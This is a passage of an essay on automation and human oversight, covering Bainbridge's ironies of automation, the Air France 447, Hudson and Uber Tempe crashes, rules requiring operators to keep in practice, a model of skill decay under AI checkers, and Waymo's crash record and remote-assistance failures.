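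That is very little practice, but the investigators did not measure how well he had flown in earlier years, so nobody can say how much skill he had lost. His wild rolling inputs resemble those of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, who turns the control too far. But a pilot who had never learned to handle an airliner at 35,000 feet would make the same inputs, and the BEA found that he had received no such training. Airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand at that height, because the autopilot does it. For hand-flying at high altitude, the crash is better evidence of never-skilling than of skill fade.

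Pilots do, however, learn to recognise a stall in their first few hours of instruction, and this one also held a glider licence, so he must once have known how. The BEA doubted that pilots reliably retain this knowledge through a career in which they almost never meet a stall. He may also have still had the knowledge but failed to use it because the alarms overwhelmed him. Experiments on pilots' skills, such as Casner's, fit either explanation.

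### Landing on the Hudson

Four and a half months earlier, on 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. According to SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, the aircraft was near 3,000 feet when it lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later the crew landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

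The pilots had a checklist for losing both engines but no time to finish it, and the industry had few checklists for losing both at low altitude. They had to decide for themselves where to land. When the birds struck, LaGuardia's runway was about 4.5 miles away and Teterboro's about 9.5. SKYbrary reports that both pilots considered the river the safest choice. They also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. This kept the flight computers in their normal mode, with full stall protection.

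So the automation helped a good deal, but the same protection also limited the captain's final attempt to raise the nose before touchdown, as the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes. In both accidents a pilot pulled back on the stick of a slow Airbus, but on the Atlantic flight the computers had stopped limiting that input. The results are therefore not a clean comparison of the crews' skill, though this doesn't make the crews equally good, since a pilot landing on water is supposed to raise the nose.

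The successful crew had not been fully trained to land on water either. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that training on the visual illusions of such a landing would have prepared them better. They were also lucky to have good visibility, calm water and nearby ferries, which picked everyone up within 20 minutes (AIN, 2010). By chance, their aircraft also carried extra equipment for flights over water.

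On 4 November 2010, a disc in one of the engines of Qantas Flight 32, an A380, burst after take-off from Singapore and cut through the wing, fuel tank and wiring. As on Flight 447, the crew faced many warnings, according to the Australian investigators, the ATSB. But here the captain could select altitude hold at once, and the aircraft levelled off while he controlled the thrust by hand. Five pilots were in the cockpit because of a training exercise. They circled near the airport, worked through the procedures, tested how the damaged aircraft handled, and landed safely.

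The ATSB concluded that the crew had managed the event as a competent team in accordance with standard procedures, though people sometimes tell this story as a triumph of improvisation. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, they had an aircraft that stayed level while they thought.

### A person paid to watch

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The woman in the driver's seat was employed to watch the road and step in if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* notes that the operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes.

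The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software then assigned her to one category after another. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, explains that Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically. The NTSB found that the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was also switched off whenever the computer was driving. Uber's system began to slow the car gently and alerted the operator a second later. At 40 miles an hour, she had about 0.2 seconds and less than four metres left. The pilots in the 1947 experiment that Fitts cites took more than a second just to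 start moving the controls.

She had been watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for an outcome over which he or she had only limited control. Flight 447 is one of her examples.

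The aftermath of the Tempe crash looks much like this. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

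There is a good argument that the operator still had a duty to Herzberg, even if the company had designed the job badly. Her whole job was to watch, and she could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the steering wheel. The road was dry and lit, and someone who was looking ahead would probably have had time to slow down. Mackworth's subjects missed signals while they stared at the clock, which is different from choosing to look at something else.

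But the company also had a duty to allow for predictable human failures. Anyone who knew the research on monitoring could have foreseen that a person alone in a car that mostly drives itself would eventually stop paying attention. One party's blame does not reduce the other's, and I think the operator deserved some, so Elish's term fits only in part. It fits exactly for the last 0.2 seconds, and it also fits the outcome in court, where the person with the least power over the design was the only one to face a criminal charge.

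On 21 May 2026, a French appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447. Both companies had blamed pilot error, but DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court fined each €225,000, the maximum, and both said they would appeal. In 2023 a court had acquitted them, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash.

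The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which the pilot's inputs were a necessary part of the sequence. The presiding judge reasoned more carefully, faulting the lower court for ignoring the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", as The Standard reports in *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The companies can be responsible for putting the pilots in that position unprepared even if the pilots flew badly.

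### The takeovers nobody investigates

All of these cases became famous because something went badly wrong or almost did. When a crew takes over and the flight lands on time, there is usually no public inquiry. A collection of accident reports will therefore contain nearly all the disastrous takeovers and very few of the ordinary successful ones. Even if investigators described every failure fairly, without calling actions errors in hindsight, we could not work out from their reports how often people fail.

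The BEA's study of thirteen other cases is valuable because it includes successful takeovers, which an analysis of Flight 447 alone would miss. Across all fourteen cases, crews failed in one, or about 7%. The true failure rate was probably lower, since the BEA knew of several other cases that it could not study for lack of data, and crews do not report every incident in a usable form.

A takeover is a save only if it prevents something that would have happened without the person, so the thirteen successful takeovers may not all have been saves. In the simulation of Flight 447, the aircraft stayed near its altitude for most of the first minute with nobody touching the stick, though it was slowly rolling and a person or device would have had to correct that. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings in the thirteen cases was three minutes and twenty seconds. A simple device that held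 the wings level and the nose and thrust steady might have kept those aircraft as safe as their pilots did. It would not have helped over New York, where somebody had to decide to land on the river.

A 2005 NASA report, which the NTSB cites in its investigation of the Hudson landing, covers a broader set of emergencies, all voluntarily reported to a US safety database. Crews handled more than 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others.

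Crews did much worse when they had no good checklist to follow, which is awkward for anyone who, like Jordan, values human operators for their flexibility. However, pilots chose which events to report, so the sample may not represent emergencies in general, and unforeseen emergencies are harder for anybody. "Handled well" is also a stricter test than getting everyone home. A crew can handle an emergency badly and still save the aircraft, even when no machine on board could have dealt with the problem.

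Good outcomes can also mislead. Before Flight 447, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew that ice could block the probes. Air France replaced the probes on its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight left Rio. They considered the risk under control in the meantime, because crews had a procedure to follow if they lost the speed readings and no earlier flight had strayed far from its path. The BEA later reviewed the recordings and the crews' accounts of the thirteen cases and found no sign that any of the crews had used the procedure.

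## Keeping people able to step in

Bainbridge thought that written procedures, such as the one for losing the speed readings, were not enough on their own for unfamiliar events. Nobody can write a procedure for every possibility, so the operator has to notice when the procedures do not fit and fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

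A company that expects its operators to take over needs other ways to keep them able to do so. Bainbridge suggests several, and says the right choice depends on factors such as how fast the plant changes, how often it fails and how much a shutdown costs.

### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's simplest idea is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would exercise their manual skill. It would also update their picture of the process, which simulator practice cannot do. She expects some readers to find the suggestion laughable, presumably because their process is too dangerous or too valuable to hand over for practice. Operators would also get practice only in whatever the plant was doing at the time, which would nearly always be normal running.

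If operators can't control the plant by hand, Bainbridge says, the company must provide a simulator. How realistic it has to be depends on the skill. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, for example that a reactor keeps getting hotter for a minute after the cooling valve opens. Simple pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, as long as there is time for the plant's readings to settle. If a fault shows only in how the readings change, the simulator's readings have to change too. Operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a simulator that closely copies the real plant, and Bainbridge regards such a simulator as a necessary cost wherever they need those reactions.

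No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Engineers also may not know how the plant would behave during a predictable fault that has never happened. Bainbridge concludes that trainers should teach general strategies instead of a specific response to each fault. For example, they can simulate rare faults that the trainees do not know about.

For example, a trainer might simulate a reactor whose cooling water is arriving too warm. Trainees who have memorised "if the temperature is high, open the cooling valve" will open it and wait, while those who have learned to check whether each action had the effect they expected will soon suspect the water. The same habit could help them with a fault that the trainer never imagined.

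Some failures leave operators a little time, but not enough to diagnose them. Bainbridge suggests that operators gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. A pilot who loses the speed readings, for example, might hold the nose and thrust steady before looking for the cause. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Somebody also has to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the practised responses cover them all.

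This practice does not help operators who do not know that anything is wrong. Bainbridge therefore wants an alarm for any rare event that operators must notice quickly, and if necessary an alarm on the alarm. In a large plant, software should also analyse the alarms and direct operators to the right place, because a mass of flashing red lights will confuse them. Displays could show the acceptable range beside each reading, but operators will not watch them if the computer almost never fails, and a computer that can work out the acceptable range could monitor the readings itself.

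She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements before they fail. In the earlier example of a slowly blocking pipe, an alarm could sound once the controller had opened the valve further every day for a week. But even when a failure is obvious, the operator may know only that something is wrong, as on Flight 447.

Bainbridge advises against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In an experiment by Ephrath that she cites, people performed worse with a computer aid than without one. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer gave them extra work.

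Bainbridge says that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them at a pace and by methods the operator can follow. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then go back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins. These methods may not be the best ones technically, so a company that bought the computer because it made better decisions than people might have to give up some of that advantage to let people check it.

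Bainbridge had similar doubts about giving operators too much help. An operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who can work out what to do himself, and he gets no practice in thinking. People also remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so an operator may learn little about the plant from a display that makes everything clear at a glance. She was only speculating about this, but it fits the later trials in which students learned less from a chatbot that gave them the answers.

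### Rules that require practice

Employers can choose among these remedies, but US regulators require a minimum of practice in two industries. *Conditions of licenses*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), requires an operator at a nuclear power reactor to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

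Working these shifts keeps operators familiar with the plant, but they may spend most of that time watching a steady reactor. Other rules, which Gan and Gan summarise, prepare them better for emergencies. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Langewiesche assumes four minutes of hand-flying for each take-off and landing, so the requirement amounts to about 12 minutes of hand-flying every 90 days. This is useful practice for landing, but a pilot could meet the requirement for thirty years without flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

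### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

In January 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to let pilots practice flying by hand when they were not busy and were outside the airspace where aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above one another. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors.

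That airspace starts at about 29,000 feet, and airlines have to use the autopilot there to keep aircraft safely apart. So the advice could not give pilots practice at the height where Flight 447 got into trouble, which they can get only in a simulator.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* that the FAA did not know whether the advice had led to more hand-flying. Its auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had industry-wide figures to check this.

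Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

Pilots could also avoid hand-flying in tests. One pilot who examined others for the FAA said that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to make fewer mistakes while being graded. Pilots' own accounts of how much they practise may also be a poor guide to their skill. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 experienced pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to fly on basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, below the FAA's standard of 4.

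By 2019 airlines had to add more manual flying to their simulator training. Pilots now practise flying without reliable speed readings and recovering from a stall, both of which the crew of Flight 447 failed to do. Examiners also test them on flying a departure and an arrival by hand.

For ordinary flights, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally. But it told airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". The rule for reactor operators is such a quota.

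A monthly quota for manual flying could encourage a pilot who was two hours short to fly them by hand in bad weather, and ten hours on calm evenings may not teach him much. But an airline that neither sets a quota nor measures practice cannot tell whether its pilots are getting any practice. In October 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed to survey airlines about how they had responded to its 2017 advice, because it had found no other source for this information. Its later request for approval, *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022), predicted that pilots would have fewer opportunities to practise.

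The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still active, makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying by hand. It also asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for practice, but as guidance it has no legal force.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to many more kinds of work. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and be aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to the full text on the European Commission's page *Article 26*. Neither article covers how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they have.

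A regulator could argue that Article 26 already covers this, since someone who has lost the required competence no longer qualifies to oversee the system. This seems reasonable, but the article does not specify how much practice is enough or how often employers should test people. The Act covers systems used in recruitment, education and migration, though, and no single practice quota would suit them all. Article 26 also lets organisations decide how to arrange oversight, so they could set their own practice requirements.

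Neither article's requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

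The amendment also relaxes a more general duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they need only take measures to support its development. Even staff who have it may be unable to do their job without AI. A radiologist, for example, may know that AI makes mistakes and still be unable to find a tumour that it has missed.

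### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

An employer may let its staff's competence decline even after thinking carefully about the risk, as in the model by Gan and Gan described earlier. They measure the ability to tell errors from sound work with d′, the statistic used earlier for people watching a display. They assume that the evidence from different sources adds up as follows:

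d′² = B + K + C

B is what people could detect without special training, K is the staff's skill, and C is what the checker contributes. In the illustration, C falls to zero when the checker breaks down. The organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound cases, so the share of errors it finds equals the share of a standard bell curve below d′ − 1.645.

Suppose B is 0.25, as in the illustration, and the staff have 2 units of skill. The formula gives the following benefit from training them to 3 units.

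| Checker | Errors found with 2 units of skill | Errors found with 3 units | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken (C = 0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 |
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Strong (C = 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

The extra skill helps a lot when the checker is broken but adds almost nothing while a strong checker is working. If the training costs the same whether the checker is strong or weak, an organisation with a strong one has less reason to pay for it.

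Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill an organisation would keep if it minimised the total cost of training, practice and missed errors. The last three columns show what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
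| Least informative | All | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model in which a period could be a week or a year. The danger is greatest just after the checker fails, before the organisation has had time to retrain anyone.

Over a long period that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During breakdowns, though, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. A publisher might accept this if the errors are misprints, but a company that maintains safety software should be more worried, especially because the model assumes that errors are no more common when the checker is down. If a faulty update both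 disables the checker and introduces new errors, the organisation will have kept too little skill even by its own calculation.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors will maintain even less operator skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm finds only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. A company that can shift the blame for an accident onto its operator, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, has a similar reason to spend too little on the operator's skill.

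The model's result depends on the checker partly substituting for skill. If a better checker instead brought up difficult cases that only an expert could judge, it might make expertise more valuable. Gan and Gan accept this. To see whether skill declines, they propose introducing a checker to teams in a random order and testing everyone without it.

### Holding skill in reserve

Gan and Gan use simple arithmetic to show why waiting to retrain staff until the checker fails may be too late. Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to find enough errors by themselves, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If their skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails, it will fall to 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729. They will be good enough in only the first of the four periods before the training helps.

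To have a skill of 1 in the fourth period, after three losses of 10%, they must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the checker fails, the organisation therefore needs about 37% more skill than the minimum. If training took twelve periods to have any effect, the organisation would need 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 times the minimum. It could manage with less if some people were already close to finishing their training, or if checking by hand kept the staff in practice.

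The 10% and the four periods are invented, so a real organisation would have to measure its own figures. Gan and Gan suggest mixing known errors with sound cases and testing staff on the mixture without the checker. The test has to count false alarms too, or somebody who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan also suggest following the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervision for anyone who falls below the minimum.

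Such tests need many cases. In the example, a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the loss of skill over one period. A small hospital would struggle to test each doctor on enough cases, though it could learn something by combining its doctors' results or by testing them over several years.

An organisation can also compensate for a lack of skill by being more suspicious while the checker is down. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, it finds 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails. It will hold up more good work, but may be able to tolerate that for a while. An organisation whose decisions can wait can postpone them until the checker works again, and may need little or no reserve of skill.

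### Cost, mistakes and transfer

An organisation could pay for this practice out of what a better checker saves. In Gan and Gan's illustration, which uses invented costs, the organisation with the best checker spends about 15% more if it must be able to find at least half of errors without that checker. Even then, it spends less than half as much in total as the organisation with the weakest checker. The requirement adds no cost for organisations with weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill. A real company could make the same comparison before it buys a machine.

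A more serious objection is that people who practise on real work will do some of it worse than the machine would have. Suppose a hospital switches off its AI for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies so that its endoscopists stay in practice. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in the trials, about 8 of those 100 patients will have adenomas missed because the AI was off. Suppose also that the practice prevents a 6-point fall in unaided detection, like the one in Poland, and that the AI is out of order for another 50 patients. The practice then benefits only 3 of those 50.

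On these figures the practice does more harm than good unless the AI is out of order for more than about 133 patients. The hospital would do better to have its endoscopists practise on recordings, where a missed adenoma harms nobody. Practice on the job could be worthwhile in a plant where it wastes a little product each week but might one day help an operator prevent an explosion.

Airlines limit the risk by having pilots practise in easy conditions. The FAA's 2017 advice tells crews to consider the weather, traffic, their own fatigue and the condition of the aircraft before they decide to fly by hand. This is sensible, but pilots then get the least practice in the conditions where a takeover would be hardest. In a simulator, they can practise flying through a storm with a failed instrument, and nobody is hurt if they crash.

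But skills learned in a simulator may not carry over to a real emergency. Simulators can teach well-defined skills. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training did. Emergencies are harder to rehearse, because part of their difficulty is that nobody expects them.

In a 2013 NASA study cited by the Inspector General's auditors, researchers presented pilots with abnormal events both in the predictable form often used in airline training and in less predictable circumstances. They concluded that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. Flight 447's copilots had practiced stalls in an equally predictable form.

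Trainers can make exercises less predictable by not saying which fault is coming, changing when it happens, and running some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Trainees would then practise Bainbridge's general strategies with some of the surprise of a real failure. This would probably help, but real emergencies are too rare for an airline to tell from its own accident record whether it does.

An airline could instead test its pilots, without warning, on a simulated fault they have never practised, and count how many handle it safely. If most fail even after better training, the airline should stop relying on pilots to handle faults of that kind.

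## Removing the operator altogether

If an airline stops relying on its pilots to handle a fault, it needs a machine that can. An engineer might then ask why machines should not handle every fault. If no tasks were left to people, nobody would have to stay in practice for them. On this view, Bainbridge's ironies come from automating only part of the work.

Bainbridge accepts removing the operator from the response to some kinds of failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thinks a machine should do it. Operators can shut the process down themselves if it can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. But some failures develop within seconds and without warning, so even an operator with a perfect picture of the plant would be too slow. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If that is impossible and the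 consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the plant should not be built.

That leaves processes that cannot simply shut down, and her example is an aircraft in the air.

### A safe state

Suppose a reactor will burst 90 seconds after its cooling fails. A sensor detects the failure in 5 seconds, and a valve takes another 20 to drop the contents into a tank of cold water, which leaves 65 seconds to spare. An operator who took ten minutes to diagnose the fault would be too late to prevent the burst. If the water keeps the mixture cool for six hours and a fitter lives an hour away, the plant needs nobody in the control room at night.

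In general, a system can do without an operator if two things are true whenever its normal control fails:

time to detect the failure + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

time the system can stay safe > time until help arrives

Both must hold with whatever equipment still works. If one power cut stops the cooling and also jams the valve, the tank is useless.

These conditions are much less strict than requiring that the machine never fail, because it can leave a problem unsolved as long as it detects that something is wrong and stops. However, the conditions do not protect against faults that the machine does not detect.

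When its automation fails, a car on a city street can usually brake to a halt within seconds and stay there. An airliner has to keep flying, find a runway and land before its fuel runs out. A device that held Flight 447 level would have gained time, but somebody or something would still have had to land the aircraft. Flight 1549 had three and a half minutes to land without engine power. An airliner without pilots would therefore need machines that could land it after almost any failure.

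Engineers classify automated cars partly by how much they rely on a driver. A Level 2 car needs a driver who watches all the time, and a Level 3 car needs one who can take over on request (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Bainbridge's ironies apply to both, as they did to the Uber test car in Tempe. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and has to reach a safe stop without help. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

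Stopping is not safe everywhere, even for a car. Floodwater washed one of Waymo's driverless taxis off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles in May 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). A car that stops in rising water or in a freeway's fast lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

### Waymo's record

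Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
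|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the top row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

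For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers to account for the 32% that US regulators estimate are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters, instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the serious-injury and airbag figures.

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed work by its own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025 (Claims Journal, 2026). They also sorted crashes into eleven types, because a good average could hide one type that the cars handle badly. The largest reduction in injury crashes was 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), for collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's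 crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the eleven types.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to 2024. Companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't, so IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than among human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The figures for single cities are rough because Waymo's driverless cars had only 64 such crashes across all cities.

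*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data, whereas the other studies rely on Waymo's count of its own miles. Its results are consistent with theirs. Junction and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, though a difference in the mix cannot show that crashes are rarer overall.

These studies give crash rates for both people and a machine on similar streets, which the 94% figure for driver error could not. Where Waymo operates, its cars have a clearly lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver.

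The average driver is a fairly easy standard to beat, though, because the benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers and old cars. The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

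Empty cars also improve the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo makes the good point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they deployed fell by the same 82%.

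The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, average drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than average drivers would still have about a 5% chance of causing none, so Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately.

The record also covers only part of driving. Quartz notes that the cars work on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. The record excludes freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November 2026 California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway trips after its cars repeatedly entered restricted areas. One drove into a construction zone, and another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Crash statistics would include these incidents only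 if they led to a collision. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* adds that Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere after the suspension.

No one can extend Waymo's result to its competitors either. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but IIHS points out that only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate.

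### Where the people went

When the software in a driverless Waymo car has low confidence about what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at the scene on a screen and answers but does not steer or brake. In early 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, and half of the agents were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

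Agents also do some of what a driver would do after a crash. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan rang the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Other people clean, charge and repair the cars, and engineers write and correct the software.

The crash rates therefore measure cars and helpers together. They show that a taxi service can do without a driver in each car, but not how the cars would perform without help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that all seven refused to say how often their agents step in.

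A remote agent's answer can make things worse. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

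The car had already reached a safe state, and the agent's mistake took it out of that state. The agent was the weak link at that moment, like the reviewer who changes a machine's right answers. But the software had needed to ask about flashing lights in broad daylight, and a month earlier Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update after other cars had passed stopped school buses. The companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it.

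### The San Francisco blackout

Agents can fall behind when many cars need help at once, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation blacked out nearly a third of the city, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks an agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. At about 5 pm these requests began to come in faster than agents could answer them, leaving cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

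Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 cars were in the area that afternoon and evening. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

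This can happen quickly. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends two questions an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents receive 6,000 questions an hour, and 70 of them can answer 8,400. Then the traffic lights go out around 800 of the cars, and each of those cars starts sending ten questions an hour. The total rises to 12,400, and the queue grows by 4,000 every hour. Only the numbers of cars and agents are realistic, but any staffing based on a normal day has this weakness. Waymo's cars all needed help at once because they had the same problem, much as Vonnegut's machinists all made mistakes at Christmas.

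The blackout also showed a problem with the idea of a safe state, because cars that were fairly safe where they stood left the people waiting for the ambulance at risk. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so they had to be moved in the right order to clear the street. That is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

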